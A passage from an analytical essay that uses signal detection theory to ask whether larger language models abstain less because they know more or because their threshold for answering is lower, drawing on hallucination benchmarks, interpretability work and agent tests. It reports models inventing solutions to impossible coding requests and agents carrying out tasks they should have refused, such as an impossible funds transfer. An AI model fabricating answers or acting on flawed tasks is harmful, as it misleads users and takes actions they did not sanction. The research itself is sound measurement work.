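The larger model got a smaller share of details wrong in every pair. In the three pairs where abstention fell substantially, however, the number of wrong or missing details rose, because the larger model described many more subjects. GPT-5 abstained on about 40 fewer questions per hundred than GPT-5-mini. It recognised the subject on about 36 of these and described the wrong one on the other three or four. Most of its additional errors were therefore details about subjects it had correctly identified, as the view predicts. (The Claude models come from different releases, so that pair is weaker evidence.)

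The benchmark also counts a missing detail as wrong. A model that left out a birthplace it was unsure of would score no better than one that made it up, so the last column overstates the number of fabrications by an unknown amount. The column doesn't show whether a larger model was more confident in its wrong details than a smaller one.

A model that recognises a subject may still get its details wrong, either because it never learned them or because it stored them in a form it can't retrieve when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these causes in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They count a fact as encoded if a model can supply it when shown the passage that precedes it in the article, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. They count it as known if the model can answer four questions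 without the passage, two in each direction. For instance, a model might know that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but be unable to name the band that played its first gig there.

In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither encoded nor otherwise managed to answer fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. A growing share of the errors involved facts that the model had encoded but couldn't recall. Such facts reached 40% of the total without reasoning and 33% with it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third without reasoning and 11–12% with it.

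Rare facts were harder to recall than common ones. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Models also had more trouble producing answers to reversed questions than recognising them among several options. Calderon and colleagues compare this to the human feeling of knowing, when people can't recall an answer but expect to recognise it.

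The definitions exaggerate the gap between encoding and recall, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would appear to encode 99% of facts and know 66%, even though every test was equally easy for it. But the definitions don't explain the whole gap. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when questions were in the original direction and 74% when they were reversed.

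The study provides little evidence about willingness to answer, because it prompted models for short replies containing only the answer and excluded replies that made no attempt from its scoring. It does show that as models grow, their typical error can shift from questions about something they have never learned to questions about something they have partly learned. Whether a model abstains on the second kind depends on whether it can distinguish recognizing something from recalling it.

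### A signal for familiar names

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a mechanism that could lead a model to answer because a name is familiar, even when it lacks the relevant fact. Anthropic's interpretability researchers traced which internal features, patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts, led Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer or decline. Some features promote a refusal by default, and others, which respond to familiar people and things, suppress them. The model answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the familiarity features for Batkin, the model consistently answered that he plays chess.

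This can also go wrong without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. They think his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall one of his papers.

Signal detection theory can show what such a mechanism would do as models grow. Suppose a model answers when a question's familiarity exceeds 1.25, and familiarity averages 1.5 for questions it would get right and 0 for those it would get wrong, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The model will answer 60% of the questions it would get right and 11% of the others, the same rates as the small model in the invented pair used to introduce d' and c. Now suppose every question is more familiar to a larger model, so both averages rise by 1, but the threshold stays at 1.25. The larger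 model will answer 89% of the questions it would get right and 40% of the others, the same rates as the large model in that pair.

The criterion c has fallen from +0.5 to −0.5, although the familiarity cut-off for answering hasn't changed. The same familiarity now indicates less knowledge, since a question at the cut-off has a 24% chance of being answered correctly, down from 59%. Counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can't distinguish this from a deliberate lowering of the cut-off. Telling them apart requires changing familiarity while keeping knowledge fixed, as Anthropic's researchers did inside the model and the easy geography quiz did in people.

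The finding comes from a single model, small for its developer's range, so it doesn't show that the mechanism becomes more error-prone with size. A larger model will recognise more names, but it will also recall more facts about them. The Gemma results suggest that recognition can at first improve faster than recall as models grow, and the frontier models' results suggest that recall later catches up, especially with reasoning. If so, errors of this kind might be most common in mid-sized models.

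### How far a large model resembles an expert

The first reason the comparison with experts fails is that Atir and colleagues linked over-claiming to people's opinion of their own expertise, which they raised with an easy quiz. Increasing a model's size raises its measured knowledge but need not raise its stated confidence. The closest equivalent to the quiz would be a prompt telling a model that it is an expert, which could be tried on a model of any size.

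Experts' careers may also affect how confident they are. A consultant may gain clients by sounding certain, while a forecaster learns every morning whether yesterday's forecast was right. Such differences between professions may be one reason the studies of experts disagree. Models of different sizes in one family usually learn from much the same text and go through much the same tuning, so if their willingness to answer differs, seniority and reputation can't be the reason.

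Human experts usually know more about one field, whereas a larger model tends to know more about nearly all of them. McKenzie and colleagues could compare each group with itself across the two subjects because the students knew more about the university and the professionals knew more about IT. A small and a large model can't be compared this way. The closest substitute is to apply the approach of Paulhus and colleagues to several model sizes in one family, mixing real items with plausible inventions and calculating both sensitivity and readiness to claim for each model.

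## Whether fewer abstentions mean a lower threshold

Most published comparisons between model sizes report only how many questions each model got right, got wrong or declined to answer. A model that declines few questions and makes many errors may have a lower threshold for answering, but a model that has learned more can produce the same numbers with the same threshold as before. People tend to conclude that the threshold is too low. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, for example, attributes Opus 5's hallucination rate of 50% to the model answering more often when uncertain.

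### What AA-Omniscience found about size

AA-Omniscience is a useful source of such counts because Artificial Analysis has given the same questions and prompt to well over a hundred models. The 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write the questions from authoritative sources, then tested them on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough. The models can't look anything up. Jackson and colleagues describe the prompt as an instruction to answer only when confident, but it doesn't specify a confidence threshold.

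Among open-weight models, accuracy rose clearly with parameter count, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nvidia's 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano beat several models of similar or larger size on the main score. Jackson and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination depends on more than scale.

That comparison pools models from many developers. The leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues published in early 2026 also allows comparisons within model families. It lists each model's accuracy and hallucination rate. Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions the model did not get right gives its share of wrong answers. The other questions it did not get right are abstentions and a few partly right answers.

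| Family | Sizes (billions) | Right | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 14, 32, 235 | 6%, 15%, 17%, 18% | 7%, 21%, 15%, 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8, 4, 9, 27, 122, 397 | 1%, 13%, 15%, 21%, 25%, 31% | 63%, 18%, 15%, 16%, 11%, 8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.27, 1, 4, 27 | 1%, 4%, 8%, 12% | 67%, 16%, 1%, 9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 | 8%, 19% | 54%, 20% |

Accuracy rises with size in all four families, but abstention doesn't follow one pattern. Even among Qwen models, which share a developer, the larger Qwen3 models abstain more than the smallest one, while the larger Qwen3.5 models abstain less. Abstention drops from the smaller Llama model to the larger one, but this may not continue at larger sizes, since Jackson and colleagues place the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 among the models with low hallucination rates.

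The smallest models account for much of the apparent fall, and their abstentions are hard to interpret. The benchmark counts an empty reply as an abstention, so some abstentions may be failures to respond. Qwen3.5-0.8B answered only 1% of the questions correctly, so declining most of them was sensible, but 97% of the answers it did give were wrong.

### Counts by tier

The table below compares product tiers of the same generation on the same leaderboard, all with reasoning on. The GPT-5 and gpt-oss models ran at high effort. Selective risk here leaves out partly right answers.

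| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 17% | 22% | 61% | 26% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 32% | 32% | 36% | 47% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 46% | 32% | 22% | 60% | 42% |
| GPT-5 nano | 18% | 46% | 36% | 56% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24% | 41% | 35% | 54% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 41% | 49% | 11% | 82% | 55% |
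| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36% | 52% | 12% | 82% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16% | 79% | 5% | 94% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22% | 72% | 7% | 91% | 77% |

The Claude models look most like the case Zhou and colleagues warned about. From Haiku to Opus, abstentions fall by 39 points, errors rise by 11 and the hallucination rate more than doubles. GPT-5 also abstains much less than its smaller versions, though nearly all of the drop is between mini and the full model. In the Gemini family, by contrast, Pro abstains about twice as often as Flash-Lite and makes fewer than half as many errors.

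In Claude and GPT-5, selective risk falls with every step up in tier, so a lower threshold cannot be the only cause of the drop in abstentions. A model that only lowered its threshold would start answering questions it was less sure of. As long as its confidence is informative, it would get a larger share of those wrong than of the questions it already answered, and selective risk would rise. The larger models must therefore know more or choose better which questions to answer, although their thresholds may also be lower. Between Sonnet and Opus, right answers rose by 13 points while wrong ones barely changed.

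The results for the next Claude generation are harder to interpret. At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 32% of the questions and Opus 4.6 on 21%, and each got 41% of its answers wrong. These abstention rates count partly right answers as abstentions.

The gap in abstention between tiers also depends on how much the models reason. At minimal effort, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 each abstained on about 10% of the questions. At high effort, GPT-5 still abstained on 11%, but mini abstained on 35%. Reasoning also raised mini's accuracy from 18% to 24%, so a higher threshold can't be the only change. In the gpt-oss models, by contrast, going from low to high effort cut abstention from 11.5% to 5.0% in the small model and from 18.4% to 6.9% in the large one.

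### Results from late 2026

Anthropic's Claude 5 generation includes Opus 5 and the more expensive Fable 5. Artificial Analysis reported that, at maximum effort on the original questions, Opus 5 had an accuracy of 61% and a main score of 37, and Fable 5 had an accuracy of 65% and a main score of 43. Since each error deducts a point, Fable 5 gave more right answers than Opus 5 without giving more wrong ones (about 22%, compared with 24%). Their hallucination rates were almost equal, at about 62% for Opus 5 and 63% for Fable 5.

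The update to Fable 5.1 changed the hallucination rate more than this difference in tier did. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. Right and wrong answers each increased by about 1.8 points, so the main score stayed level. Slightly lowering a threshold near 0.5 would also add right and wrong answers in roughly equal numbers. A lower threshold is therefore a plausible explanation, but other combinations of changes could produce the same result.

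Comparisons like these need to use figures from a single run of the leaderboard. When Fable 5 launched, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gave its hallucination rate as 55%, about nine points below the figure Artificial Analysis used in September. The launch entry for Fable 5 also included answers from the older Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Anthropic's safety system passed about 8% of tasks across the full set of tests to Opus 4.8, mostly scientific questions.

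In late 2026, the hallucination rate of GPT models fell sharply from one generation to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. Gemini's rate had already fallen from 91% for Gemini 3 Pro to 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with accuracy almost unchanged at 56% and 55%. A higher threshold alone would have made the models abstain on some questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, so the newer models probably also knew more or chose better which questions to answer. These changes are as large as any difference between tiers in the table.

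In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions, leaves out those that had become too easy, and uses a different grader model, so its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort both have hallucination rates of 4%. These rates can't show an effect of size, because the leaderboard doesn't give the models' sizes and the models ran at different effort settings.

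A model also doesn't need much knowledge to have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B ranks third on the new version, at 8%. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in Jackson and colleagues' September results on the old version, at 1%.

### The gpt-oss pair and impossible code

The gpt-oss models provide a cleaner comparison of sizes. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested both on 270 programming requests that nobody can satisfy. Some ask for a mathematical impossibility, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others mention a software package that sounds real but doesn't exist. The study also included 91 similar requests that can be satisfied, to catch models that refuse too much.

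| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Invented a solution, all impossible requests | 46% | 46% |
| Refused | 39% | 36% |
| Gave a sound answer without refusing | 15% | 18% |
| Invented a solution, theoretical impossibilities | 30% | 26% |
| Invented a solution, plausible but nonexistent things | 79% | 80% |
| Refused a request that could be satisfied | 0% | 0% |

The larger model refused three percentage points less often than the smaller one and gave sound answers instead, such as using the real package when the request misspelled its name, so its lower refusal rate doesn't show that it was less cautious. Three points is only about eight requests, and each model's rate of invented solutions has a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the two models are practically indistinguishable overall.

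Neither model refused any of the satisfiable requests, so both have a hit rate of 100%, but their thresholds could still differ. Sensitivity (d') and the threshold (c) are both calculated from z(hit rate), which is infinite at 100%, so the data can't determine either one. Finding where each model starts refusing work it could do would require harder satisfiable requests.

The same study includes another pair of models from one family, with a very different result. Qwen2.5-Coder invented solutions to 69% of the impossible requests at 7 billion parameters and to 37% at 32 billion. Refusals rose from 18% to 48%, and again neither model refused a satisfiable request.

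The number of refusals also depends partly on how people ask. Across all 17 models, requests for an example for internal documentation led to invented solutions 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests from someone who said they were learning the language. Each request had only one framing, so the two groups contain different tasks, but the framings ranked in the same order after the researchers adjusted for the type of request.

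### Two calibrated models with the same threshold

A larger model can abstain less and make more errors without lowering its threshold. In an invented example, a smaller and a larger model are both perfectly calibrated, and both answer when their confidence is above 0.5. They differ only in their confidence about the questions.

| Confidence | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% of questions | 20% of questions |
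| 0.6 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 40% |

The small model answers the questions in the last two rows. It gets 12% + 18% = 30% of all questions right and 8% + 2% = 10% wrong. The large model answers twice as many questions and gets 24% + 36% = 60% right and 16% + 4% = 20% wrong.

| Result | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 30% | 60% |
| Wrong | 10% | 20% |
| Abstained | 60% | 20% |
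| Hallucination rate | 14% | 50% |
| Selective risk | 25% | 25% |

The large model makes twice as many errors as the small model and has more than three times the hallucination rate, but 25% of each model's answers are wrong. The extra errors come from questions that the large model has a 60% chance of getting right, where the small model usually has a 10% chance. The large model could avoid 16 of its 20 errors per hundred questions by raising its threshold above 0.6, but it would also lose 24 right answers. With a one-point penalty for each error, its score would fall from 40 to 32.

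The hallucination rate rises so sharply partly because its denominator is the number of questions the model doesn't answer correctly. That number shrinks as the model learns more, so each error counts for more. For example, Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% and main score of 67 on version 1.1 imply that it got only 12% of the questions wrong, but its hallucination rate is about 57% because those errors are more than half of the 21% it didn't answer correctly.

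This can even penalise a model for learning. Artificial Analysis combines its tests into an overall index that gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose Fable 5.2 turned abstentions on 1% of the questions into right answers and changed nothing else. Its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, and its index score would fall slightly.

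### How the criterion moves when the threshold does not

The criterion c can also change while the confidence threshold t stays the same, even though signal detection theory separates c from sensitivity. In the example above, the small model would get 36% right and the large one 62% if they had to answer everything. The usual formulas give a criterion of about +0.02 for the small model and −0.96 for the large one, although both have a threshold of 0.5.

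The reason is that c takes no account of how many questions lie under each evidence curve. To work out the relationship, assume two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means d' apart, and put zero halfway between them. At a point x on the evidence scale, the "right" curve is e^(d'x) times as high as the "wrong" curve. Let p be the share of questions the model would get right if it had to answer. Its odds of being right at x are then

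p/(1 − p) × e^(d'x)

At the cut-off, x equals c, and for a calibrated model these odds equal t/(1 − t). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(t/(1 − t)) = c × d'

At a threshold of 0.5, the second term is zero, so c depends only on p and d'. Suppose d' is 1.5 for both a small model that could get 30% of the questions right and a large one that could get 60%.

| | Small model | Large model |
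|---|---|---|
| p | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| t | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | +0.56 | −0.27 |
| Right | 17% | 51% |
| Wrong | 7% | 13% |
| Abstained | 76% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 8% | 26% |
| Selective risk | 28% | 20% |

Both models answer exactly when they are more likely to be right than wrong, even though the criterion c indicates a bias toward abstaining in the small model and toward answering in the large one. For the large model to have the small model's criterion of +0.56, its threshold would have to rise to 0.78. If a study finds the same c in a small and a large model, the large one may therefore have a higher threshold.

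The choice of questions also affects the criterion. If a benchmark drops its easiest questions and the large model's p falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the model's criterion rises from −0.27 to 0 at the same threshold and sensitivity. This is another reason not to compare results across the two versions of AA-Omniscience.

### Why counts can't settle the matter

The shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%, so once two of them are known, the third follows. Counts therefore provide two free numbers, while the model behind them has three unknowns: p, d' and c. With Φ for the function that turns standard deviations back into a proportion, the reverse of z, the equations are

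right = p × Φ(d'/2 − c)

wrong = (1 − p) × Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Two equations can't determine three unknowns, so many combinations of knowledge, sensitivity and criterion fit the same counts. The table shows how widely these combinations vary for the models at the two ends of the Claude 4.5 range. Each row gives an assumed value of p and the values the other two unknowns would need to reproduce that model's published counts, with partly right answers treated as abstentions.

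| Model | Assumed p | d' | c | Chance of being right at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.20 | 1.75 | −0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.15 | 0.32 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.47 | 1.64 | −1.10 | 0.13 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.50 | 0.99 | −0.88 | 0.30 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.55 | 0.37 | −0.77 | 0.48 |

Three explanations for why Opus abstains less than Haiku fit the published counts equally well. If Haiku could get 20% of the questions right and Opus 47%, the two models have nearly the same sensitivity and the same cut-off, and Opus abstains less almost entirely because it knows more. If the true figures are 30% and 47%, the chance of being right at the cut-off is 0.32 for Haiku and 0.13 for Opus, so Opus will answer with a much lower chance of being right. If they are 20% and 55%, that chance is 0.14 for Haiku and 0.48 for Opus, so Opus needs a higher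 chance of being right before it answers.

Measuring p directly would require a run in which the models must answer every question, like the one for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Asking more questions while still allowing abstentions wouldn't help, because it would only make the same two numbers more precise.

### Four causes and how to measure them

Even together, p, d' and c do not show whether a model accurately estimates its chance of being right. A model with a cut-off at a 0.3 chance may estimate that chance correctly and answer anyway, or it may estimate it at 0.6. A fall in abstentions therefore has four possible causes, each with its own measurement.

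| Cause | What changes | Measurement that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| More knowledge | The model could get more questions right (p) | Accuracy when the model must answer every question |
| Changed sensitivity | The model separates questions it can and can't answer better or worse (d') | d' from a forced run and a free run, or AUROC, with allowance for lucky guesses |
| Inflated confidence | The model is less likely to be right than its confidence implies | Forced-answer accuracy at each level of confidence, especially near the cut-off |
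| Lower threshold | The model accepts a lower confidence (t) | The confidence at which it switches from abstaining to answering |

A change in sensitivity (d') can raise or lower the abstention rate. Suppose a calibrated model with a threshold of 0.5 could get 30% of the questions right. If d' rises from 0.5 to 1.5, its abstentions fall from 96% to 76%, because it can now pick out some questions worth answering. For a model that could get 60% right, the same improvement raises abstentions from 20% to 37%, because it can now pick out questions it should skip. Better self-assessment may therefore make a small model abstain less and a large one abstain more.

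Inflated confidence and a lower threshold are the hardest to tell apart, because both lead a model to answer questions it is less likely to get right. To separate them, researchers need a confidence score for each question, collected the same way for every model size. They can then group the questions by confidence and measure what share of each group the model gets right when forced to answer, and what share it chooses to answer when free to abstain. If a larger model still starts answering at a confidence of 0.7, but its answers at that level are now right only half the time, its confidence has become inflated. If it instead starts answering at 0.5, and its answers at that level are right half the time, its threshold has fallen.

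Average calibration error isn't enough to tell whether the threshold has dropped, since a model can be well calibrated on most questions and overconfident in the narrow range where it decides whether to answer. The confidence that researchers measure may also differ from whatever drives the model's choice. In the Qwen3 family, agreement between repeated replies became more informative with size, while the confidence percentages the models stated stopped improving. A threshold fitted to one signal might therefore appear to move when a threshold fitted to the other did not.

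These last two causes also call for different fixes. A developer can sometimes correct inflated confidence by rescaling it, as Kadavath and colleagues did with temperature, and an operator can then apply whatever threshold suits the task. If the model's confidence is accurate but it answers even when that confidence is only 0.3, there is no error for rescaling to correct, and the developer has to change the instructions or the reward for abstaining.

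## Whether sensitivity and criterion change with size when measured separately

Few tests of factual questions include both runs needed to measure sensitivity and criterion, but two studies from 2026 measured sensitivity and criterion for many models on a related decision, whether to act. Each test fixes the right decisions in advance, regardless of what the model knows, so the share of cases that call for action is the same for small and large models. This removes the shift in c that greater knowledge causes on factual questions, but it means neither study measured abstention on facts directly.

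### A scale of evidence with a fixed zero

FLIPACT, the test that Dong and colleagues built, asks whether using a particular tool would be wise in a particular situation. For example, a room is very dry, the goal is to bring it back to normal, and a person uses a humidifier. Each situation has a number for how far things are from normal, from 1 ("slightly") to 3 ("dangerously"), and each tool has a number for how strongly it acts. The evidence for acting is how much closer to normal the tool would bring things:

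evidence = distance from normal before − distance from normal after

The right answer is yes when this is above zero. Suppose the humidifier adds two steps of moisture and an industrial dehumidifier removes three:

| | Humidifier | Industrial dehumidifier |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (2 steps from normal) | 2 − 0 = +2, yes | 2 − 5 = −3, no |
| Dangerously wet room (3 steps from normal) | 3 − 5 = −2, no | 3 − 0 = +3, yes |

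All four questions require the same knowledge of what the tools do, and only the state of the room changes the answer. The main set has 1,880 questions, and the answer to half of them is yes. Language models labelled the direction and strength of each tool, and a fixed rule computed the answers. Some labels are debatable, since a model from another family put only 67% of a sample of tools in the same strength band. But randomly changing labels at that rate barely altered the tested models' ranking.

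The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's answers:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (evidence − τ)))

The slope, a, measures sensitivity. If it is steep, the model answers yes much more often when the tool would help than when it would do harm. The crossing point, τ, is the level of evidence at which the curve reaches 50%, and it serves as the criterion. Like c, it is positive when the model is biased against acting. Zero on the evidence scale means the same thing for every model, so τ doesn't depend on a benchmark's mix of examples the way c does.

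The fitted curve describes the models only roughly. For the median model, the share of yes answers was between 13% and 17% at every level of negative evidence and between 40% and 52% at zero or above. Models responded to whether a tool worked in the right direction, but hardly at all to how much it would help. In 9 of the 21 models with the best-determined criteria, the share of yes answers never reached 50%, so their τ is only the point where the fitted curve crosses 50%. Dong and colleagues therefore rely more on the sign and rank of τ than on its exact value.

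### Sensitivity and criterion within families

The study covers 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, all but five of them tested without reasoning. The table shows the families in which the researchers could estimate the criterion for at least two sizes. The last column is the share of yes answers that the fitted curve gives at zero evidence, calculated from a and τ.

| Family | Sizes (billions) | Sensitivity (a) | Criterion (τ) | Yes answers at zero evidence |
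|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4, 8, 14, 32 | 0.34, 0.44, 0.57, 0.58 | above 3, 2.78, 2.36, 0.14 | under 27%, 23%, 21%, 48% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4, 9, 27 | 0.55, 0.66, 0.57 | 2.93, 2.88, 2.68 | 17%, 13%, 18% |
| Gemma 2 | 9, 27 | 0.34, 0.44 | 2.91, 1.68 | 27%, 32% |
| Gemma 3 | 12, 27 | 0.39, 0.45 | 2.17, 1.77 | 30%, 31% |
| InternLM2.5 | 7, 20 | 0.25, 0.41 | −1.03, below −3 | 56%, over 77% |

Sensitivity rises with size in every family except Qwen3.5, where it peaks at 9 billion parameters. The smallest models can barely do the task. Gemma 2 2B has a slope of only 0.05, and Qwen3-0.6B answers yes to essentially everything. Much of the gain comes at the lower end of the size range, since Qwen3 hardly improves between 14 and 32 billion parameters.

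The criterion moves towards zero with size in the Qwen and Gemma families, which makes the larger models look less reluctant to act. Dong and colleagues warn that part of this drift follows from rising sensitivity. In their data τ is almost exactly proportional to c divided by d', so τ moves closer to zero if sensitivity rises while c stays the same. The last column roughly undoes that division because it depends on the product of a and τ. By this measure, Qwen3.5, Gemma 3, and Qwen3 between 8 and 14 billion parameters barely change with size, while Gemma 2 becomes slightly more ready to act. The only large changes are at Qwen3-32B and in InternLM2.5, which was already on the permissive side and moves further from zero in the bigger model.

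Across all the models, the criterion shows no relation to size, because developers' typical values differ so much. In the clearest case, Mistral-Small-24B went from a criterion of +2.18 in its earlier release to −1.10 in its later one, a bigger difference than between any two sizes in the table whose criteria have exact values. The criterion also changed abruptly between other generations. Qwen3.5-27B has about the same sensitivity as Qwen3-32B, but its criterion is 2.68 instead of 0.14. InternLM went from below −3 in its 20-billion-parameter model to above +3 in a newer one with 8 billion.

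Reasoning also affects the comparison between sizes. Dong and colleagues tested ten models with and without reasoning. It raised sensitivity significantly in the four models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, but in none of the larger ones. Its main effect in the larger models was to make them readier to act, though not in all of them. Qwen3-8B's criterion fell from 2.78 to 1.69 while Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.14 to 0.40, so the gap between them shrank by about half.

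The researchers also moved the criterion within individual models. They altered the internal activations of four models to favour acting, then trained an unaltered copy of each to imitate the altered model. This moved the criterion towards acting by 1.0 to 4.4 points, with no significant change in sensitivity. Training the same models on the correct answers instead raised their sensitivity and brought the criterion close to zero.

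### A preference for the word "No"

A model that keeps answering "no" may be biased against acting, or just biased toward the word "no". To separate the two, Dong and colleagues asked 16 models the same questions with the wording reversed so that "no" meant acting, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. A model biased against acting will then tend to answer "yes", while one biased toward the word will keep answering "no".

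If r is the reluctance to act and b is the preference for "No", the criterion is r + b on the original wording and r − b on the reversed wordings. GLM-4-32B's criterion was +2.56 on the original wording and averaged −4.28 on the reversed ones. Solving for the two gives r = −0.86 and b = 3.42, so the model's apparent reluctance was a preference for "No", and without it the model leaned slightly towards acting.

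The same separation changes the picture across sizes:

| Family | Sizes (billions) | Original wording | Reluctance to act (r) | Preference for "No" (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8, 14, 32 | 2.34, 2.62, 1.05 | 0.95, 2.04, 0.63 | 1.39, 0.58, 0.41 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4, 9, 27 | 3.57, 3.37, 3.07 | −0.42, 0.32, −0.17 | 3.99, 3.04, 3.24 |
| Gemma 2 | 9, 27 | 3.65, 2.50 | 4.55, 2.80 | −0.90, −0.30 |
| Gemma 3 | 12, 27 | 2.31, 2.45 | 2.44, 3.42 | −0.13, −0.97 |

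Reluctance falls with size only in Gemma 2. It rises in Gemma 3, rises and then falls in Qwen3, and stays near zero in Qwen3.5, where the criterion was almost entirely a preference for "No". These numbers are rough because answers to the reversed wordings were noisier and the curve fitted badly for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B. For values beyond 3, only the sign is reliable.

Even the original wording gave somewhat different results in this run. Qwen3-32B's criterion was 1.05, compared with 0.14 in the main results, and the drift in Qwen3 depends mostly on that model. The drift within families is therefore weak evidence that larger models are readier to act. Dong and colleagues also note that the drift is based on three to five models per family.

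Factual tests could have a similar problem, because tuning might teach a model to use or avoid the phrase "I don't know" regardless of its evidence. The measured criterion, c, would then include that habit.

### Agents that should have stopped

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests commercial models as agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. It contains 263 pairs of tasks set in 42 simulated environments. An agent can complete one task in each pair as asked. The other task is the same except for a single change that means the agent should refuse or ask a question first. The change might remove a necessary tool, leave out which patient the user means, or make two records disagree about whether the approved version of a document is from 2024 or 2025. In one task, the user asks to transfer $5 million from a personal account that holds less than $5,000.

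The researchers tested 17 models. A program checked whether each agent took the critical action, and a language model judged whether its final message amounted to abstaining. They calculated d' and c from the language model's judgement alone, treating abstaining as the response, so a positive c in their results means a readiness to act. The table reverses the sign of c to match the other numbers here, which does not affect d'. Because half the tasks call for action, the product of c and d' also determines the chance that acting is right at the cut-off, which the last column shows.

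| Model | d' | c | Chance that acting is right at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.46 | −0.29 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.63 | −0.29 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | −0.85 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | −0.56 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.27 | −0.49 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | −0.76 | 0.27 |

The higher tiers of Claude and Gemini are better at telling tasks they should complete from tasks they should abstain from, and are, if anything, less inclined to act when they shouldn't. In Claude, the difference in criterion (c) between Haiku and Opus is clear, while the difference in sensitivity is small enough to be due to chance. Gemini is closer to the reverse. Flash and Pro both completed about 91% of the tasks they should have, but Pro correctly abstained on 65% of the others and Flash on 44%. Pro's c is closer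 to zero, but the chance of being right at the cut-off is nearly the same for both models, so better sensitivity can explain most of the change in c without a higher threshold.

DeepSeek's two models have almost the same d', but the newer one is readier to act by 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.41. Liu and colleagues say they would expect this difference from training that rewards action, though they did not examine DeepSeek's training.

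None of these comparisons isolates size. Haiku 4.5 came out in 2025 and the other two Claude models in 2026, Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro belong to different releases, and the DeepSeek pair is one release and its successor. Sensitivity and criterion can change considerably between releases even within the same size tier. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, c fell from −0.04 to −0.47, while d' dipped from 1.39 to 1.20 and then rose to 1.78. That change in c is larger than the one from Haiku to Opus or from Flash to Pro.

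Some of the difference between tiers also comes from whether the agents explained why they stopped. The judge read only the final message, so it counted an agent that stopped without explanation as not having abstained. This happened in 17% of Haiku's runs on tasks it should have declined and 7% of Opus's. If these runs counted as abstentions, Haiku would have abstained correctly on 82.5% of those tasks instead of 65.5%, and Opus on 86.1% instead of 79.0%. The gap between them would shrink from 13.5 points to 3.6. The gap between Gemini's tiers would shrink less, from 21 points to 15.

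In some tasks, an agent can discover the problem only by using a certain tool. Haiku never used that tool in 13% of these runs and Opus never used it in 1%, so d' here measures how thoroughly an agent looks for evidence as well as how well it judges that evidence. But in 74% of all failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the result that should have stopped it.

### What a sentence in the prompt can do

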